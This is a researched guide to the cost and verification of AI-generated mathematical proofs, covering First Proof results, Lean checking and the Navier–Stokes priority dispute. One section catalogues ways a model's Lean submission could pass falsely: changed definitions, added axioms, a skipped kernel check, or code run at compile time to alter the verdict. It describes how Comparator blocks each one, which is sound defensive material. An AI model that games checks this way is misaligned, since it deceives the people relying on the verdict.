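| Problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 ✓ | $49 ✓ | $189 ✓ | $142 |
| 2 | $12 ✓ | $86 ✓ | $562 ✓ | $85 |
| 3 | $16 | $712 ✓ | $637 | $80 |
| 4 | $10 | $951 | $208 | $79 |
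| 5 | $11 | $313 ✓ | $642 | $61 |
| 6 | $11 ✓ | – | $218 ✓ | $72 |
| 7 | $13 ✓ | $44 ✓ | $480 ✓ | $115 ✓ |
| 8 | $14 | $321 | $757 | $198 |
| 9 | $8 ✓ | $36 ✓ | $516 ✓ | $81 |
| 10 | $8 | $673 | $589 | $100 |
| Total | $117 | $3,186 | $4,799 | $1,014 |

Moonshot used 41 times as much computation as its base model, GPT-5.5 Pro, but passed the same five problems, if we count GPT-5.5 Pro's retry on Problem 6. The extra computation may have improved some of Moonshot's failed answers, such as the one to Problem 8, which the referees thought an expert might be able to complete.

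ProofCouncil did better. It cost $215 to run on the four problems that GPT-5.5 Pro had solved on the first try, and $2,970 on five that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed. Its answers to two of those five passed. Excluding Problem 6, which ProofCouncil didn't answer, each additional pass cost about $1,540.

ProofCouncil spent little and used few tokens on the easy problems. With a limit of $100 per problem, it would probably still have passed the four problems it passed cheaply, and spent about $700 in total. The remaining $2,500 or so bought the proofs of Problems 3 and 5. Time was also a limit, since ProofCouncil and Moonshot both ran for about 23 of the permitted 24 hours.

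The harnesses also differed in how much they read. In Abouzaid and colleagues' logs, ProofCouncil read about 15 tokens for every token it wrote, while Moonshot read about two. This suggests that ProofCouncil reread earlier drafts and reports much more, although the logs alone can't show that this is why it passed more problems. Most of what ProofCouncil read was cached, meaning the provider had already processed the text and charged much less for it.

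#### October

In October, ProofCouncil's nine correct answers cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's seven cost $36, so the two additional correct answers cost $926 each. The extra spending also bought better references. First Proof reports that the reviewers found adequate citations in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers still received negative average scores for exposition.

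ProofCouncil could also call other models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro, which First Proof did not test separately. Any of these models might have solved the extra problems without a harness, so the $926 figure does not establish the price of a proof.

The difference could also be luck, because each system ran only once. ProofCouncil missed one problem and Astra missed three, so on the problems that only one of them solved, ProofCouncil won either 2–0 or 3–1. If the two were equally good, ProofCouncil would do at least that well with probability 1/4 or 5/16, respectively. Including June's 2–0 result over GPT-5.5 Pro, and again assuming equally good systems, lowers the probability to between 6% and 11%. So ProofCouncil probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

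Two other entrants used their computation badly. MerLean did worse than Astra alone. Humanize, which used a weaker open-weight model, solved nothing and cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil. A harness can lose correct answers that its base model would have found, and it can't make up for a base model that is too weak.

The most useful comparison would give the base model the same budget as the harness. First Proof could have run Astra about 52 times on every problem for $1,888. If Astra had a 10% chance on each of the three problems it missed, it would almost certainly have proved all three at least once. The user would then have had to find a correct proof of each among 52 confidently written drafts, and much of what a harness does is help with that search.

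Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compare several systems on the June problems, although model verifiers did the grading. The Plain baseline passed four problems, Codex six, the Danus harness seven, and their own Ansatz ten. Plain passed Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, the same four that GPT-5.5 Pro solved on its first try and that ProofCouncil solved cheaply, so these problems apparently needed no harness. The higher totals are harder to trust because a verifier's mistakes matter most on problems where correct proofs are rarest.

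### Where the gains flatten

Measuring the effect of extra computation means running the same model on the same problems at several budgets. A single high score, such as Aletheia's result of about 91.9% on the olympiad-style proof problems in IMO-ProofBench, shows what a model can achieve with a large budget, but not how much worse it would have done with a smaller one.

Adamczewski tested the same models on integer-sequence conjectures with limits of $50 and $200 per conjecture. Each model scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher with the $200 limit. The $200 figures come from a random subset of 100 conjectures, so a few of those points could be due to chance.

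The FrontierMath Erdős attempts suggest a similar pattern at higher cost. Astra settled two conjectures in attempts that cost at most $300, and three more in attempts that cost up to $617. More expensive attempts settled no others, although there must have been many of them, since the average attempt cost roughly $1,100. Astra may be able to settle other conjectures for $5,000, but these attempts provide no evidence that it can.

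Success may therefore keep rising slowly as the budget doubles, and the curve for any one model may level off when only lemmas with $p$ close to zero are left. The evidence fits both descriptions. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more produces more results, and they call for a systematic study of how the number of results grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

#### Newer base models

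Within months, a newer base model can solve more problems at any given cost. In June, ProofCouncil passed six problems at a cost of $3,186. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly from single prompts, for about 1% of that sum. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough. The price of a single prompt also fell, from about $12 per problem with GPT-5.5 Pro to $3.60 with Astra.

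FrontierMath Erdős shows the same thing on a fixed list of problems. Many of the 17 solutions known by 29 October 2026 came from OpenAI's newer, unreleased model. Its costs aren't known in enough detail for a fair comparison, but it evidently found proofs that Astra had not found in repeated attempts.

Public models have kept changing since the October test. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes a project that was already using a successor to GPT-6 Astra by 30 November. Any price per proof from the October test may therefore be out of date by the time someone uses it in a budget.

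First Proof's organisers worry that the cost of computation could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. Falling prices ease that worry for lemmas that can wait, but they don't help a mathematician who is competing with a better-funded group on the same problem today.

### Starting with the cheap model

One way to save money is to let a cheap model try everything first. The VeriContest experiment did this with 1,325 theorems about programs. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the study, proved 1,146 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 then proved the remaining 179, starting from Luna's failed attempts. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone. The true saving was somewhat smaller than the difference, because the cost of some Luna sessions wasn't recorded. The median proof also took longer, at 32 minutes compared with three for Opus alone.

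Luna proved 86% of those theorems, and Lean showed immediately which ones were left. Neither would be true of hard lemmas with proofs in prose. If First Proof had run GPT-5.5 Pro in June and then ProofCouncil only on the five problems that the model failed, it would have spent about $3,090, only 3% less than with ProofCouncil alone, because nearly all the money goes on hard problems either way. Starting with a single prompt is still worthwhile for someone with one lemma, since the lemma may be easy.

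### When to stop

A user can decide whether another attempt is worthwhile by comparing its expected benefit with its cost. Let $V$ be the value of a correct proof, $c$ the cost of an attempt and $r$ the cost of reading a draft that the verifier has accepted, all in dollars. Another attempt pays for itself on average if

$$ptV > c + \big(pt+(1-p)f\big)\,r.$$

Suppose that a proof is worth $1,000, an attempt costs $3.60 and a careful reading takes $200 of someone's time. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ as before, another attempt is worthwhile as long as $p$ is above about 1.9%. Near that threshold, reading wrong proofs costs more than twice as much as running the model, so a better verifier would save more than a cheaper model.

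Nobody knows $p$ for a new lemma, but every failure is evidence that it is low. In the earlier example, $p$ is 0.2 for half of the lemmas and zero for the rest, so the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the lemma is in the provable half has fallen from 50% to 25%, and the next attempt has a 5% chance. After eleven failures, that chance is 1.6%, which is below the threshold. The user, who has spent about $40 by then, should stop repeating the prompt.

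A harness is the next thing to try, but only for a lemma that matters. In June ProofCouncil solved two of the five problems that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve, at an average of $594 per problem, so a run made sense only if a proof was worth about $1,500 or more. By October that threshold was about $900. The base model had tried each of those problems only once, and the odds are probably worse for a lemma it has failed to prove eleven times.

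A working rule is to make about ten attempts with the strongest base model available, then stop unless something changes that could raise $p$. A model from another company, a hint or a narrower version of the lemma might raise it. If the drafts keep failing at the same step, the model can try that step as a separate problem. If the proof is worth the cost, a harness is worth trying once, with a spending limit set in advance. If that fails too, it makes sense to keep the best partial draft and run the same prompt again when a stronger base model comes out.

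## Checking whether the proof is correct

In the example above, reading a draft carefully cost more than fifty times as much as generating it. A reader can reduce that cost by first checking the places where models most often go wrong.

### An order for reading a prose proof

1. Confirm the statement. Compare what the draft proves, word for word, with the lemma you asked for, and look for extra assumptions, a weaker conclusion or altered definitions. Problem 1 of First Proof's June test asks whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. Abouzaid and colleagues report that Momus also added an assumption it didn't need and spent most of its answer verifying it. On Problem 10 it invented a definition of the central concept, so its argument had nothing to do with the question. Nobody knows the right answer to an open problem in advance,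 but if two drafts reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong.

2. Find the step that carries the difficulty. Ask why the lemma isn't obvious, then look for the passage that deals with that obstacle. The June referees found that models wrote out routine steps in detail and passed over the hard ones, so the length of a passage is a poor guide to its importance. In Moonshot's answer to Problem 5, the hard part was a list of conditions that would each imply the result, with no proof that any of them held. Sometimes the draft points to the right place. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem labelled one step the "key point", and that was the step it got wrong.

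3. Check every cited theorem against its source, starting with those in the hard step. QED's verifier makes the same check, including whether the theorem's conditions hold where the proof uses it. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two sources. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. A bad citation therefore doesn't make a claim false, but the claim now needs a proof of its own.

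4. Test small cases. Suppose a draft claims that the inequality in Problem 3 holds for every probability $p$ up to 1/2. Take three weights of 1/3 and $p=0.4$. The weighted sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three variables equal 1, which has probability
$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3 = 0.352.$$
This is less than 0.4, so the claim is false. Intermediate lemmas deserve the same treatment. Doubling every length was enough to refute the two inequalities at the start of Momus's answer to Problem 4.

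5. Read the rest, line by line. This can be slow even when the proof is right. One referee rated Moonshot's answer to Problem 6 essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". If a step resists checking, ask the model to prove it as a separate lemma.

If the draft fails one of the first four checks, sending the specific objection back to the model is usually better than reading on. After the model repairs the proof, the checks need to start again from the statement, because the model may have changed it to make the proof work.

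### Experts and second models

Four kinds of verifier can do some or all of this work.

| Verifier | What it examines | What its approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert referee | The whole argument, and whether a gap is repairable | Errors the referee missed |
| Second model | The whole argument | Errors that both models tend to miss |
| Consequence-based scoring | Whether the solution helps a model answer related questions | Gaps in individual steps |
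| Lean | Every step of the formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether the prose proof is right |

Of the options in this table, only experts can reliably judge whether a short passage leaves out harmless detail or the central argument of the proof. They can also disagree, as when the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 needed major revisions or deserved rejection. Human proofs need checking too. Expert reports before the June test led to revisions in some of the contributors' own solutions. The main drawback is that experts are scarce. Physics World describes a shortage of people with the skills to check proofs as fast as AI systems produce them.

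A second model can check a proof immediately, and some model reviewers find errors that others miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, after which a model-based reviewer called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three times without raising any objections. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

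OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. All of these are successes for OSVerify, so they don't show how often it misses an error or objects to a correct step.

If a reference solution exists, a user could instead ask a model whether the new answer agrees with it. That checks only the conclusion, which can be true even if the argument is wrong.

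### Scoring a solution by its consequences

A model may be better at using a solution than at judging it. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, put a proposed solution into a model's prompt and ask the model to solve related questions whose answers they know. A correct solution should contain a method that helps with these questions, while a wrong one should help less or mislead. With $n$ related questions and $T$ attempts at each, the score of a solution $C$ is the share of attempts that succeed:

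$$U(C)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{jt},$$

where $v_{jt}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at question $j$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

One of their questions asks for a number associated with a symmetry group of type $D_8$. The answer is 11,504, the number of objects called left cells. A wrong solution also reduces the problem to counting left cells, but then mistakes them for irreducible representations and gets 170. A related question asks for the same number for type $E_7$. A model that copies the wrong solution will probably repeat the mistake and fail, while one that copies the correct solution will at least be trying to count left cells.

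Mathematicians wrote 70 research-level questions for the test, along with 122 variants. For each original question, Son and colleagues collected an expert's solution and nine written by models, of which four were correct and five wrong. They then scored the solutions in two ways, both using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Direct grading ranked a correct solution first 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% for consequence-based scoring and about 50% for choosing at random. The chance that a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one was 71.4% with direct grading and 79.6% with consequence-based scoring. Both methods used 64 runs, so additional runs don't explain the improvement.

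Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the direct judge had scored above average and the new method had scored below average. Of these, 71% omitted steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, 69% contained invalid reasoning, and 31% relied on a named result for an important claim without deriving the result or stating its conditions. First Proof's referees complained of the same faults, which suggests that a direct judge is weak at catching the problems that most need checking in model-written proofs.

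Consequence-based scoring has limits. On easier contest problems, a smaller model ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time when it judged solutions directly, compared with 85.6% under consequence-based scoring. It could often solve the related questions whatever solution it had seen. If the related questions are too hard, the model fails on all of them and the score is equally useless. The method also needs related questions with known answers, which may be difficult to supply for a new lemma.

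A proof that takes the right approach but has one serious gap could still score well. Even in GPT-OSS-120B's best result, the top-ranked solution was wrong about a quarter of the time. So the scoring method is more useful for choosing which of several drafts to read first than for deciding whether to accept one.

### What Lean guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the file adds. But the formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

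*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of Lean accepting a definition of a number that doesn't exist. Suppose $n$ is defined as the smallest natural number for which $x+y=n$ has no solution in natural numbers. No such $n$ exists, because $x=n$, $y=0$ is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a file can define $n$ this way, set $r=1/(n+1)$ and prove theorems about $r$ without any error message. Whoever reads the formal statement has to look for hidden default values like this one.

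Asking other models to check the translation isn't a safe substitute. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project from spring 2026 in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using mainly AI systems to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and he couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

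#### False passes and how Comparator blocks them

A file can also compile without proving the intended statement. FrontierMath Erdős uses a checking program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, which is designed to catch this even if the submitter is trying to cheat. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and Comparator compares the model's submission with it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the main ways of cheating and what stops each one.

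| Method | What the submission does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Different theorem | Proves a statement that merely resembles the target | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Changed definition | Redefines a term so that the target becomes trivial | Everything the statement depends on must match the trusted copy |
| Added axiom | Assumes the result, or leaves a `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
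| Skipped kernel check | Switches the kernel check off, or inserts results without it | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |
| Trust in the compiler | Uses `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code instead of the kernel | The command adds an axiom that Comparator doesn't allow |
| Interference | Runs code during compilation to alter the verdict | Comparator compiles the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and decides the verdict outside it |

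A reader can easily miss a changed definition. If a file defined "odd" as "equal to 1", the lemma about odd squares would have a one-line proof, but its statement would look the same.

In FrontierMath Erdős, the model can also modify its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, but this doesn't affect the check, because only the source text of its proof leaves its working environment and Comparator checks that text with a clean installation.

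Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. They also have to get the trusted statement right, since Comparator can't check whether it expresses the intended problem. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a public library of formal statements. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom read each of them to confirm it matched the original problem. Someone who needs a single lemma proved can likewise write or approve the statement before the search starts and keep a copy that the model can't edit.

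### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A correct Lean proof of the right statement may still leave the accompanying prose unchecked. To show this, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. Testing $x=0$ exposes the mistake, because the product is $-1$ but $p(0)=1$. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean accepted a proof of it, but the written proof is still wrong.

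Bastounis and colleagues also examined the Lean code that OpenAI released with its announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Their study, published on 6 October 2026, found that the code does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, though a reader might reasonably have assumed that it confirmed that argument. The paper is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it "is not written for humans". International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that another AI model spent a further 17 hours formalising the result after OpenAI's agents had produced the proof.

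#### Two mismatches

The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns periodic functions of two variables. Given a function $F$, the lemma bounds the solution of an equation, written $N^{-1}F$, together with its derivatives up to order $m$. The bound in the paper uses derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+4$, and the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order $m+5$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

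The paper's proof and the Lean proof both split $F$ into waves, one for each pair $k$ of whole numbers. Solving the equation can multiply the size of a wave by about $1+|k|$, while each extra derivative of $F$ provides a factor of $1/(1+|k|)$. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of size $1/(1+|k|)^3$. There are roughly $r$ pairs at distance about $r$ from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of $r\cdot r^{-3}=r^{-2}$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power in place of the third, so it needs one more derivative. Its bound is true, but it requires more of $F$ than the bound printed in the paper and so doesn't establish that bound.

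This looks like an ordinary simplification from formalisation and gives little reason to suspect that the paper is wrong. The second mismatch is more substantial. It is in an estimate involving the pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions have the same velocity. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies in space. The proofs of the bounds differ too. The paper cites a theorem about certain operators that the Lean proof doesn't use, so Lean hasn't checked whether the paper applies the theorem correctly.

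#### What remains proved

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem but that its contents differ from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. That reply is compatible with the study's finding, but if there are two proofs, the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct.

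Lean can establish the theorem without checking the paper's proof, because the formal proof and the paper's proof share only their conclusion. If the formal statement expresses the Navier–Stokes problem correctly, Lean has established the answer, even if Lemma 8.6 is false as printed. The model translating the paper had to produce code that Lean would accept, and it could do so by repairing a faulty step or replacing a correct one. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere must either check the paper's proof of it or settle for the version with five extra derivatives.

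Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation into Lean exists. The problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can answer in all cases. But the result is about all possible texts, including ones built to be difficult, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version.

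If the lemma only has to be true, reading the formal statement and running Comparator is enough. If the prose proof will be published or reused, somebody should match each of its lemmas to a Lean theorem and compare the assumptions, bounds and main steps. A model can help. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which part of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, it described each of the two mismatches in under four minutes. Confirming them still required careful reading of the paper and the code. Any lemma with no Lean counterpart needs the same checks as an ordinary prose proof.

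## Establishing what is new and crediting earlier work

A correct proof can repeat a result that a mathematician published decades ago. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that he was amplifying a post by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had said only that the ten problems were "listed as open".

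Thomas Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. Sellke had accurately described the problems as listed as open, but Weil presented them as unsolved. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts soon disappeared.

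GPT-5's work was still useful, because anyone working on one of those ten problems could now stop. The papers it found were evidently hard to find, since the person who maintains the list had missed them. Similarly, the contributors of the two candidate problems that Abouzaid and colleagues dropped from the June test apparently didn't know the results that the models found.

But recognising that two differently worded statements are equivalent is a different skill from constructing a proof, so the ten Erdős papers are little evidence of how well GPT-5 would prove a lemma with no published proof.

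### From an exact match to a new combination

Earlier work is easiest to recognize when a paper proves the same statement in much the same terms. A known result is harder to spot when it is worded differently, and Problem 3 of the June test shows how much the wording can differ. In that problem, weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that add up to 1 are each selected with probability $p$, and the question is when the selected weights sum to at least $p$ with probability at least $p$.

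All four systems missed the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is that if $n \ge 4k$, any $n$ real numbers with a non-negative sum have at least $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ subsets of size $k$ whose sums are also non-negative. The conjecture isn't stated in terms of probability.

To translate, subtract the average from each weight and let $x_i = w_i - 1/n$. The $x_i$ add up to 0, so the conjecture applies to them. A subset of $k$ of them has a non-negative sum exactly when the corresponding weights add up to at least $k/n$. The conjecture therefore says that the weights in a random subset of size $k$ add up to at least $k/n$ with probability at least

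$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the probability is exactly $k/n$, the chance that the subset contains the weight of 1. With $p = k/n$, this is almost the inequality in Problem 3, except that the subset has a fixed size, whereas independent selection gives a random number of weights. The contributors needed a further argument to get from one to the other. A search for papers on weighted random sums would probably have missed the ones about subsets.

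A theorem is new if nobody has combined the tools in its proof to prove it before, even when every tool is already known, as with the unit distance counterexample. The tools still need citations.

A single answer can contain both known and new material. In ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3, the result for $p=1/k$ was already known from work by Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz, the main tool was a restated version of a known conjecture, and only the result for $p=2/k$ seems to be new. The user therefore has to judge separately whether each main claim is new.

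### How to search for earlier work

1. Try other names for the objects. Restate the lemma without its specialised vocabulary, then ask what people in neighbouring fields would call the same things, and search for each version. A model can help if the request is to find an existing proof rather than to write one. Open every paper it names, because models also invent references.

2. Look for stronger theorems. The lemma may be a special case that nobody has bothered to state. A search for the inequality in Problem 3 at $p=1/5$ might find nothing, although the theorem of Alon and his co-authors covers it. Replacing particular numbers with variables and dropping assumptions gives more general statements to search for. It is also worth looking for known counterexamples to those.

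3. Follow the citations. Start from the closest paper, read what it cites, and then go through the later papers that cite it. This can lead to work that uses the same technique under a title with none of the expected keywords.

4. Repeat the search for each important step of the proof. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 9 states and proves a lemma without a citation, although both the lemma and its proof were already in the literature.

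5. Ask somebody in the field. The author of the closest paper is a good choice, and a few lines with the statement and the main idea may be enough. Someone who knows the literature may recognise the result within hours, as happened with Erdős Problem 333.

A search can find an earlier proof but can't show that none exists. A careful write-up says where its authors looked and claims only that they know of no earlier proof.

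### Citations in the First Proof tests

The June referees recorded two kinds of citation fault: missing citations to relevant work, and citations that were wrong, irrelevant or invented. Some answers had both. Nine of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten answers had at least one fault, compared with six of ProofCouncil's nine. The table combines the two systems and counts GPT-5.5 Pro's retry on Problem 6 as a pass.

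| Fault | 11 answers that passed | 8 answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant work not cited | 7 | 1 |
| Citation wrong, irrelevant or invented | 2 | 7 |

In the answers that failed, a bad citation often replaced the hard step, as when GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem for Problem 4. Such a citation is a reason to doubt the proof, while a missing citation mostly affects credit and was common in proofs that were otherwise sound. The pattern is strong, though the sample is only nineteen answers from two related systems.

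Some wrong citations are harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 2 credits Michael Sadowsky with a smooth Möbius band, but his band is smooth only to first order. Halpern and Weaver built the first fully smooth one, so citing them instead repairs the proof.

Citations were better in October, but First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate ones. At least three of Astra's seven correct proofs and at least two of ProofCouncil's nine therefore lacked adequate citations. The grading had changed since June, so the June and October figures aren't directly comparable.

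#### Borrowed or found again

Problem 1 of the June test was to find a mathematical structure whose symmetries are each easy to compute but have no single common description of a certain kind. Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro produced similar correct solutions. Neither solution mentioned Dan Turetsky, whose paper *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure* uses similar arguments. The referees wanted citations to that paper and two others. They thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had been exposed to Turetsky's work, partly because the paper's title shares keywords with the problem.

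A finished proof doesn't show whether the model took the argument from an earlier paper or found it independently, as mathematicians sometimes do. If the model looked up the paper during the run, the logs may record it. The logs won't show whether the model saw the paper in training, and asking the model wouldn't settle it, since its answer would just be more generated text.

A shared idea is weak evidence of copying, because two people who solve the same problem may need the same construction. But two answers to Problem 2 use Richard Schwartz's choice of labels, which the mathematics of Möbius bands does not require. This is strong evidence that the systems drew on his paper.

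This uncertainty matters to someone judging what the model can do, but the person publishing the proof has to cite Turetsky either way and should also say what the model did. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about fluid in a porous material, is a good example. It names its predecessors in the title and states that the three used Claude to pick out the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it, and that they left much of the bookkeeping to Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

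### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 7 September 2026 Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge announced a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can "blow up". In a blowup, a smooth flow develops a singularity within a finite time. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Alpöge took part in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. The next day OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction.

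#### Allegation and denial

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress in the preceding week and then used their method on the full problem. The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex. In an account quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI used the drafts.

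OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. The company adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine also reports a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training, but this statement does not cover any earlier sessions.

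The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI proposed when they spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge as an author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes that he asked for Alpöge's name to be removed.

#### What the mathematics can show

Both proofs belong to a line of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who construct blowups by applying an outside force to the fluid. The smoother the force, the harder it is to attribute the blowup to the force itself. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes how smooth the force was in the earlier work and in Alpöge and Buckmaster's.

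| Result | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Euler | Limited smoothness, about one and a half derivatives |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| OpenAI, on the way to its main result | Euler | None |
| OpenAI, main result | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |

OpenAI points out that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no force. That supports its claim to have solved Euler independently, but Buckmaster's complaint is about Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's.

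A public source could explain the similarity, so it doesn't show that OpenAI used their drafts. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and its paper discusses the two mathematicians' research. The official problem allows a forced version, and OpenAI says that it gave every official version to separate groups of agents, so the choice of a forced version isn't suspicious in itself.

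The rumour did affect OpenAI, which by its own account started work on 1 September because it had heard that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that includes Navier–Stokes, had been solved. News that a problem has been solved is a hint even if it contains no mathematics, because people learn from it that an attempt is worth the money.

#### What is still unknown

No public evidence shows that OpenAI's staff or agents read the drafts. Outsiders don't have the records that could show whether its models learned anything from them in training. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI may train on what people enter in personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business products and the API by default. Drafts entered in personal accounts could therefore be used in training, but that isn't evidence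 that these drafts were.

OpenAI recognises Alpöge and Buckmaster's priority on the forced Euler problem. The two have since written their own manuscript on Navier–Stokes, which *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) lists among its references.

The law is unlikely to settle such cases. In *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, Im (2026) finds the allegation plausible but sees few remedies for researchers. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas or methods, and a court might decide that a researcher who uploaded a draft had given up any trade secret claim.

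Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has raised the same question. Notebookcheck reports that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months talking to ChatGPT about a problem on matchings in networks. After OpenAI produced a proof, Thom asked whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. Thom says Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. He argues that the reply addressed only direct access.

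Researchers with unpublished ideas can check an AI tool's training setting before they paste in a draft, and keep dated copies of their work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*, Buckmaster told CNBC in October that he still uses Anthropic's tools but avoids entering ideas he considers original into AI systems.

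## Judging results from models that outsiders cannot run

OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with a model that nobody outside the company can run, and it has since published hundreds of other results from the same model. Such announcements usually claim both that a theorem is true and that the model found the proof with little computation or help. Anyone who has the proof can check the theorem, but outsiders mostly depend on the company's account of how the model found it.

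To judge the theorem, ask:

- What exactly does the proof establish? Famous problems have special cases and weaker versions, and headlines often leave out the difference.
- Who has checked it, and what did they read? An expert may have read the whole argument or only the formal statement.
- Is a formal proof public, so that anyone can run it through Lean again?

To judge the model, ask:

- How many problems did the company try?
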